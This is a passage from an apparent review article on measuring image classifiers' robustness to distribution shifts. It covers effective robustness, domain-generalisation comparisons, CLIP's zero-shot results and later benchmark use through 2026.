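Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure. They start from two models, A, which gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and B, which gets 90% and 76%. Model B scores higher on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for Model A. They want to call Model A more robust, and they need a baseline to say by how much.

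They write acc₁(f) for model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. They then take models that people trained on ImageNet with no robustness method and no extra data, and fit a curve β that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The effective robustness of a model is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A standard model on the curve has ρ = 0. The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale reflects how much harder it is to go from 98% to 99% than from 50% to 51%.

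Suppose the baseline for standard models is that a certain shift halves the odds of a correct answer. Plotting accuracy under the shift against accuracy without it, both on logit scales, then gives a straight line, because halving the odds subtracts ln 2 from the logit.

| | acc₁ | Odds | Halved odds | β(acc₁) | acc₂ | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 |
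| Model B | 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 |

Model A does 8.3 points better than a standard model of its accuracy would, and Model B does 5.8 points worse.

A high ρ is not enough to make a method useful, because ρ can rise while accuracy falls everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying a method to model f, then

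τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose a robustness method had turned Model B into Model A. The method would have raised ρ by about 14 points, but τ would be 75 − 76 = −1, so anyone who wanted correct answers on shifted data would do better to use Model B. A useful method needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) defines "effective robustness" as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, and warns readers that this differs from the earlier definition. The ratio doesn't correct for accuracy in the same way. Under the invented baseline, a standard model at 80% has a ratio of 0.83 and a standard model at 90% has a ratio of 0.91, although both have ρ = 0. The choice of definition can reverse a finding. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rose during training, but the trend was negative under the original definition. Ponnock's main comparisons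 avoid this problem by matching models on standard accuracy, so the models rank the same under both definitions.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if standard models fall close to a common curve. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how often they do, using more than 3,000 trained models. Some used classical techniques such as random forests and nearest neighbours (which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training set). For each shift, they plotted the models' accuracy on familiar data against that on shifted data, with both axes on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit.

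The points often fell very close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. In these cases the dependable way to do better on shifted data was to do better on familiar data, which makes it hard for a specialised method to add anything further.

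Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical setting in which such a line appears. Each picture is a point in a space with d dimensions, and the two classes form round clouds with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the width of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, chosen without knowledge of that direction, they prove that with high probability

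Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier at 90% falls to about 82% and one at 99% falls to about 95%. The random movement hardly matters when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction that any given classifier relies on.

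The proof also suggests that a model could get above the line only if its training contained some information about the direction of the shift, which a broad pretraining set might supply. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, with higher accuracy on both axes. But on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with unfamiliar camera positions on the ground but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

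Some shifts have no clear line. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Results were also irregular on a version of iWildCam that divided the training and test pictures differently, and on several corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially Gaussian noise. The noise result fits the theory, which requires the shift to preserve the shape of the clouds. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes that shape, and R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures.

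These exceptions limit the usefulness of effective robustness (ρ), which has no clear meaning on Camelyon17 because there is no dependable baseline to subtract. They also leave room for training methods to help, since models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ a great deal in these cases.

### The test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues applied their measure to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than standard ImageNet. The synthetic conditions included corruptions, stylised pictures and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unmodified pictures from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two collections of video frames.

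Most methods gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. The contrast between corruptions and ImageNetV2 is especially clear:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | ρ on ImageNetV2, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
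| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | 47.9% | +0.55 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (ε = 4/255) | 62.4% | 32.4% | +0.53 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram pictures | 85.1% | 64.8% | +1.54 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google pictures | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.23 |

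DeepAugment and AugMix together added almost 17 points of accuracy on corrupted images but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at about zero. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because a second standard ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained had an effective robustness of −0.36, 0.41 points higher than the first. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

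Some individual corruptions, including brightness, predicted results on natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. But training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes did not give it meaningful effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Training on more data was the main exception, but the gains were small. The best models had a ρ of one to two points on ImageNetV2. Google's EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the collection, lost 7.5 points to the shift, while a standard model of the same accuracy would have lost 8.6. More data did not always help, as the ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures shows.

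Taori and colleagues think that the diversity of training data matters more than its quantity, but they could not demonstrate it. They trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell and effective robustness stayed the same. This fits the idea that more pictures of the same kind don't help, but it could also mean that more data helps only beyond ImageNet's size, which they did not test.

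ImageNet-A needed separate treatment because its makers had used ResNet-50 to filter its images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, and above that level each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The robustness methods made little difference. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also reports only a small gain, from 2.2% to 3.9%, for a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix.

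### Where the methods did help

The same study contains evidence in the methods' favour. One group of tests used short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person, and counted a classifier as correct only if it labelled every frame in the run correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one collection of these runs and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense, since they are trained to keep the same answer when a picture changes slightly. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that an untreated ResNet-50 usually got more of the videos right. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models, the average τ was −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second.

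On one set of single video frames, a few simple augmentations had positive ρ and τ. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave it a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3 points. The benefit did not extend to the other natural shifts. The estimate is also less certain because standard models followed the baseline less closely on this set.

ImageNet-R provides the strongest evidence for the training methods. Taori and colleagues added it to their collection and found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness (ρ) of 10.2 points on a ResNet-50 and 11.2 on a ResNeXt-101. Among methods other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network with extra noise-removing layers reached a ρ of 22.7 and a relative robustness (τ) of 5.7, so even adversarial training could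 help with renditions. The largest gain, 29.1 points, again came from a model with extra training data, though nobody knew how many renditions that data contained.

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their ImageNet-R results as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. Their collection of naturally blurry photographs gave further support, with DeepAugment and AugMix together cutting error from 58.7% to 51.7%. But Taori and colleagues' claim was about consistency across shifts, and the two teams' results agree on that point.

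Hendrycks and colleagues found little of this benefit on their other datasets. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts in Google's street photographs, then tested them on French ones. Error roughly doubled, from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French figure by only 1.3 points, and DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. On clothing photographs with changed viewpoints, sizes and degrees of occlusion, almost all of each method's improvement matched its gain on pictures like those it was trained on.

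The augmentation methods seem to make a network less dependent on texture and fine detail, which helps when the shift changes those features, as noise, blur and embroidery do. But a French pharmacy differs from an American one in its architecture and signs, and a network can't learn those differences from randomly distorted photos of American pharmacies.

### Ordinary training against domain generalisation

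IRM and group DRO are methods for domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on several domains and tested on a new one. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such algorithms, often testing them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reran nine of them under equal conditions on DomainBed's seven datasets, which include PACS and Office-Home. One of the nine was ERM, which is ordinary training on all the training domains pooled together.

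Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for every algorithm and held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times to measure how much the results varied by chance, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the algorithms on held-out domains. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across domains, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

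| Algorithm | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made the comparison. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the previous best. They suspect that the earlier baselines were weak. Most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 with strong augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the apparent progress in domain generalisation may therefore have come from comparing new methods with poorly trained ordinary networks.

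The two columns matter because a researcher facing a new domain has no labelled pictures from it to use in choosing settings. Some earlier papers did not explain how they chose theirs, so they may have used the test domain. IRM's results on Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, show how much this can change a result. The dataset consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue that changes between domains, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% there and ERM scored 58.5%. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. IRM could work, but finding the right settings required labelled data from the test domain.

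The averages make IRM and group DRO look slightly worse than they were. Most of their deficit comes from DomainNet, where they trailed ERM by 5.5 and 7.5 points. Across the other six datasets, both were within half a point of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not rule out that these algorithms can help. They also question whether the datasets are a sensible test, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few.

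*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that the results were disappointing because existing algorithms added too much training error. Error in a new domain is at most the error on the training domains plus the gap between the two. Most domain-generalisation algorithms try to narrow the gap by adding a penalty P to the training error R and minimising R + λP. But the penalty can pull the network away from the solution with the lowest training error, and an algorithm that narrows the gap by three points while adding three points of training error achieves nothing. The paper instead minimises P only among solutions that already minimise R, and its results support this explanation.

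WILDS tested the same methods on more realistic shifts, with similar results. Koh and colleagues tried CORAL, IRM and group DRO alongside standard training, and large performance gaps between familiar and unfamiliar data remained. In 2021 Sagawa, Koh and colleagues extended WILDS with unlabelled data, such as extra tissue images from the new hospital, so that methods could adapt to a new domain without labels from it. Methods designed to use such data had only limited success. On Camelyon17, even a real improvement would be hard to detect because accuracy at the new hospital varies so much between training runs.

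### Ineffective from the start, or overtaken later

IRM, group DRO and the other domain-generalisation algorithms were ineffective from the start as general remedies for unfamiliar domains, at least on the datasets used to test them. In a comparison Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in July 2020, ordinary training matched these algorithms using a ResNet-50, without web-scale pretraining. Calling the algorithms obsolete is too generous, because it implies that they once worked and that something better replaced them.

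The augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment made networks more robust to corruptions and renditions, even after controlling for accuracy, but they never helped much with ImageNetV2 or French shopfronts. By 2020 the Instagram model had overtaken them on renditions, possibly because its training data included renditions, but they were still ahead on corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues' tables compare augmentation with Instagram pretraining but include no model that had both, so they can't show that pretraining made augmentation redundant.

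Adversarial training is a different case because it was designed to resist attacks rather than natural shifts. In Taori and colleagues' tests, it raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy under attack from about 21% to 60% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 76% to 62%. That loss of ordinary accuracy made it a poor general-purpose robustness method.

In 2020, Taori and colleagues also concluded that even 1,000 times more data was far from closing the gaps on natural shifts, and that closing them would probably take new algorithms. Their evidence counted against most of the existing methods, but it gave little indication of how well models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, would do on the same test sets a year later.

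## How the test sets were used to judge and explain pretrained models

OpenAI didn't train CLIP on ImageNet's labels, but researchers could score it on most of the robustness sets because those sets only require a model to choose among class names. CLIP did much better on several of them than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. Researchers then used the same sets to find out why, and to find the distribution shifts on which pretraining made little difference.

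### How CLIP classifies an image

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector, or list of numbers. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own text, so that the two point in more similar directions, and lowers it for all mismatched pairs. The only data augmentation was a random square crop, so elaborate distortions like those of AugMix and DeepAugment do not explain CLIP's results.

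CLIP can then classify pictures zero-shot, which means without any labelled examples from the task:

1. Put each class name into a phrase, such as "a photo of a lighthouse".
2. Use the text encoder to turn each phrase into a vector.
3. Use the image encoder to turn the picture into a vector.
4. Choose the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the class names are worded. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Using a phrase instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 phrases added another 3.5. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

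### CLIP on seven natural shifts

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and two collections of video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the ImageNet validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

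Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, later compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers of the same design. The table gives their accuracy figures for two ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 62.7% | 35.1% | 22.2% | 35.8% | 0.8% |
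| CLIP, zero-shot | 59.9% | 52.6% | 60.5% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 22.8% |

The CLIP network is 16 points worse on ImageNet but 25 points better on renditions and 13 points better on sketches. The ImageNet-A column is unfair to the other network, because ImageNet-A excludes pictures that a ResNet-50 could recognise. CLIP gets fewer ImageNetV2 pictures right, but its accuracy drops only 7 points from ImageNet, compared with 13 for the other network. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 predicts about 46% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scores about six points above that prediction, and this difference is called its effective robustness.

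Some of CLIP's measured advantage came from flexible class names. One of the video collections has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so Taori and colleagues counted an ImageNet classifier's predictions of baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver as "person". CLIP can use "person" directly as a class name. Giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large improvements on a few datasets. This flexibility is useful in practice, but the gain is little evidence of how well CLIP recognises unfamiliar pictures.

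Radford and colleagues then fitted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its image encoder fixed and training a simple classifier on the encoder's output, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly, and almost all of the gain in effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy fell on four of the sets, by amounts ranging from 1.9 points on ImageNet-A to 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the set that most resembles ImageNet.

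Effective robustness fell mainly because the fitted model's ImageNet accuracy rose, which raised the score that the baseline predicts for shifted pictures. The model's actual score on those pictures stayed about the same. Surprisingly, a gain equal to roughly three years of progress on ImageNet brought almost no improvement elsewhere. Radford and colleagues could not say whether the classifier had learned cues that work only on ImageNet. When they used fewer labelled examples, from one to 128 per class, effective robustness declined gradually as the number of examples grew.

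How much of the gain disappears seems to depend on the model and how it is fitted. When Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP encoders on ImageNet in *Interpreting CLIP*, effective robustness fell, but for almost all pretraining datasets it stayed well above that of networks trained only on ImageNet.

### Tracing the gain to the training data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. The paper compared models by effective robustness because their ordinary accuracy varied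 widely.

They ruled out the number of images as the explanation without running a new experiment. They cited Taori, Miller and their colleagues, who had found that training on random fractions of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged. This is the weakest of the controls, since removing images from a small dataset may not predict the effect of growing to 400 million. However, CLIP models trained on only 15 million images also showed effective robustness, so some gain is possible without hundreds of millions of images.

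To test the effect of text in training, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and captions. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images, creating ImageNet-Captions. They trained one ResNet-50 on images and captions using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. On most shifts the two kinds of model followed the same line, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison depends on fairly weak models.

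A further experiment approached the same question from the other side. YFCC-15M is a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images, and CLIP models trained on it do show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues removed as much of the language as they could:

1. They trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to produce similar vectors for two distorted versions of the same picture.
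2. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names. A caption that mentioned a church, for example, gave its image the label "church". They discarded images that matched no class or more than one, which left 1.7 million.
3. They trained the network from the first step as an ordinary classifier on these labels.

The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. The two models had similar effective robustness. The captions still supplied the labels, but a simple text search had replaced the text encoder.

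To test the effect of the prompts, Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model. They changed the phrases, the source of the class names and the number of synonyms, and sometimes surrounded the class name with random words. Certain prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally bad on both test sets and so narrows the gap between them without improving accuracy on either. To test the effect of the contrastive objective, they evaluated networks pretrained on ImageNet with three image-only methods, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, and found little or no effective robustness.

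The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training data. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause. There is strong evidence that the training images matter, but weaker evidence that their diversity is the important property, because none of the controls varied diversity alone. A broader collection also contains more pictures that resemble the test sets, which could explain the same result.

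Crabbé and colleagues also found that 16 zero-shot CLIP encoders, covering five network designs and six pretraining datasets, were all more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, with or without captions. When they compared the two groups internally, they found that many of the robust encoders had outlier features, which are numbers in the final vector far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust networks had them. Such features might help to identify a robust model when its training data is secret. But the fine-tuned models had no outlier features and still kept some robustness, so a model without them isn't necessarily fragile.

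### Shifts that pretraining did not fix

Pretraining helped much less on ImageNetV2 when models were also fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the 55 had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points.

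Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a classifier gives a weight to each feature of a picture, starts from pretrained weights w₀, and then trains on a new dataset until its error stops falling. They prove that, under certain conditions, the final weights are

ŵ = w\* + P w₀

where w\* depends only on the new dataset, and P keeps the part of w₀ that concerns directions in which the new dataset doesn't vary. A dataset of daytime photographs, for example, contains no information about how to treat darkness, so pretraining determines what the classifier does at night. But if 90% of the cats in the dataset are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the dataset does determine how much weight the background gets, and pretraining can't change it. Pretraining should therefore help with pictures unlike those in the fine-tuning data, but not with misleading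 patterns within that data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on altered versions of ImageNet. In one, a colour tint was linked to particular classes in training but not in testing. In another, the classes became more or less common. Neither change introduced a new kind of picture, and pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either. Their effective robustness was high when the test pictures had tints absent from training or were upside down. The prediction also held for real images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where pretraining helped more on pictures that a separate classifier could easily tell apart from ImageNet's.

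The 55 models' maximum of 1.80 points is consistent with CLIP's roughly six points on ImageNetV2, because only CLIP was tested zero-shot. It also agrees with Radford and colleagues' finding that fitting CLIP to ImageNet removes most of its effective robustness.

FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS, has both kinds of problem because its test images come from later years and some regions are underrepresented. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on it and also tried Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's final layer on group-balanced data. Each approach gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave more, as they mostly corrected errors on different images. On this shift, at least, a specialised method still improved a model pretrained on web data.

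Wang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models also scored lower than ImageNet classifiers of the same design on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C and on stylised ImageNet pictures. They report an average deficit of 11.8%, but that figure includes adversarial attacks. They describe CLIP's effective robustness on these tests as comparable to that of the standard models. This suggests that CLIP had no special weakness to corruptions, and scored lower because it started from a lower accuracy on clean pictures and had no robustness advantage to make up for it.

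CLIP also had a weakness that the older test sets were not designed to find. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class several times across each ImageNet picture. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 still got 68.7% right, but CLIP's ResNet-50 fell to 22.6% and predicted the written class 40% of the time. CLIP learns from text and images together, whereas an ordinary classifier's training does little to teach it to read words in a picture. High scores on old test sets don't rule out new failures like this in models trained in a new way.

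### What ImageNet accuracy alone would not have shown

The shifted test sets showed that the best zero-shot CLIP model and the original ResNet-50 were very different, even though their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. The baseline from earlier models showed that this difference was unusual. Judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, training on 400 million captioned images might have seemed to achieve no more than training on 1.28 million labelled ones. Keeping the test sets separate also helped, because an average over ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch would have hidden the contrast that led Cohen-Wang and colleagues to their explanation.

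Other benchmarks might also have revealed the change. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, including ones for reading text, recognising actions and guessing where a photograph was taken, and its breadth was obvious from those too. The old test sets were also not enough to identify the cause. That took new experiments, which used the old test sets for measurement, and a new training set, ImageNet-Captions.

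A more basic objection is that effective robustness is measured with ImageNet as the standard data. Crabbé and colleagues report that when Shi and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement with YFCC-15M instead, no model they studied, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. On this view, CLIP's high effective robustness mostly means that it is less specialised to ImageNet than models trained on ImageNet.

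I think a narrower conclusion survives this objection.

Radford and colleagues asked whether ImageNet classifiers failed because of deep learning in general or because of ImageNet. The old test sets helped answer this question. Neural networks trained on other images did not fail on them in the same way, so much of the problem lay in the training data.

### Use from 2023 to 2026

If training data determines robustness, a benchmark for training data is useful, and *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides one. Entrants choose training images and captions, for example by filtering a pool of 12.8 billion pairs from the web, and then train a CLIP model with fixed code and a fixed amount of computing. The score is the model's average over 38 tasks, including six variants of ImageNet (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, its companion set ImageNet-O, and ObjectNet)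 and three WILDS datasets. These nine robustness sets make up almost a quarter of the tasks. *DataComp* does not list ImageNet-C among its ImageNet shifts.

DataComp is better evidence that researchers carried the older test sets into their own later work than that independent groups adopted them. Its team included Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, who had worked on ImageNetV2, and Pang Wei Koh, who had worked on WILDS. Several members of the team had also worked on Fang and colleagues' study.

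Meta's *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent example. The team trained a network with seven billion parameters on images without captions or labels. To test it, they kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output using ImageNet. They did the same for other leading models, including Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2, which both learned from captioned images. All columns below show accuracy except the last, where lower is better.

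| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |

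DINOv3 is only 1.1 points more accurate than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet, but it is 10 points better on ImageNet-R and almost 13 points better on ObjectNet. The older robustness sets could still show large differences between models that scored almost the same on ImageNet. DINOv3 also nearly matches the models trained on captions, which supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that language is not essential for robustness.

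ImageNetV2 shows much less change. DINOv3's accuracy is 7.0 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a drop only half a point smaller than that of EfficientNet-L2, which had about the same ImageNet accuracy in 2020. Measured against Taori and colleagues' baseline, DINOv3's effective robustness is about 1.6 points, within the range that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for fine-tuned models.

On ImageNet-C, DINOv3 has an mCE of 19.6, far below the 53.6 of the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the best ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 comparison. This gap shows how far the best scores have moved, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining, because DINOv3 also has hundreds of times as many parameters, uses a different design, and takes larger input images. Its error on clean images is about half as high, 11.6% compared with 24.2%. DINOv3's result shows that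 large pretrained models can do well on corruptions, even though CLIP had no advantage on them in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Siméoni and colleagues also applied effective robustness, a measure devised for image classifiers, to object detection, where a model must draw a box around each object as well as name it. They tested on COCO-O, which contains the same classes as the standard COCO dataset under six kinds of shift. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 66.4, while the baseline predicted about 30, giving it an effective robustness of 36.8. The best earlier system in their comparison had an effective robustness of 34.7.

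Researchers were still using the original sets in late 2026. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to evaluate a method that adapts models during testing. To reduce computation, it uses only the most severe of ImageNet-C's five corruption levels, so its ImageNet-C scores are not comparable with scores averaged over all five.

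Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used the sets to study whether a classifier's confidence reveals its mistakes, a central concern of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier. The usual measure of confidence is the probability the classifier gives its top answer. Shin and Kim combined this with a measure of how much a picture's internal features differ from those of training pictures in the predicted class. They tested five networks on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, for a total of 385 conditions. Their method matched or beat the usual measure in 382 of them, though often by a small amount. The largest gains were on natural shifts, including ObjectNet, which they had kept aside as a further test.

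*Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) measures effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures from ImageNet and other sources, against a baseline from 67 classifiers trained on labelled images. The average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models was −3.7 points with the original labels, which made them seem less robust than the baseline, but +2.1 with corrected labels. A model trained on images and text helped propose the corrections for pictures from outside ImageNet, which could favour similar models, but the corrections also raised the zero-shot models' effective robustness on the ImageNet pictures. Enough wrong labels in a test set can change whether pretrained models appear more or less robust than older classifiers.

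## Whether the old test sets still measure robustness

Whether scores on the robustness sets still mean what they meant in 2020 depends on the test set and on what someone wants to conclude from it. Researchers still report these scores, but that shows only that the sets are still in use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a principle from psychological testing: validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, not to the test itself. They write this as

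M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for some further assumptions, and I for the conclusion. Suppose a classifier gets 90% on ImageNet-R. Concluding that it can recognise drawings and paintings of those 200 kinds of object requires little more than good labels and typical pictures. Concluding that it can cope with kinds of picture it has never seen also requires that it has never seen drawings or paintings. That was nearly true of networks trained on ImageNet. It is false of networks trained on the web, so the same score no longer supports the conclusion that ImageNet-R's makers had in mind.

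### Copied images and familiar kinds of image

Sample contamination means that the training data contains copies or near-copies of the test images. Domain contamination requires only images of the same kind, such as other pencil sketches. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a similarly broad definition for text, counting a model as contaminated if it trained on material like the test, even if its developers did so on purpose.

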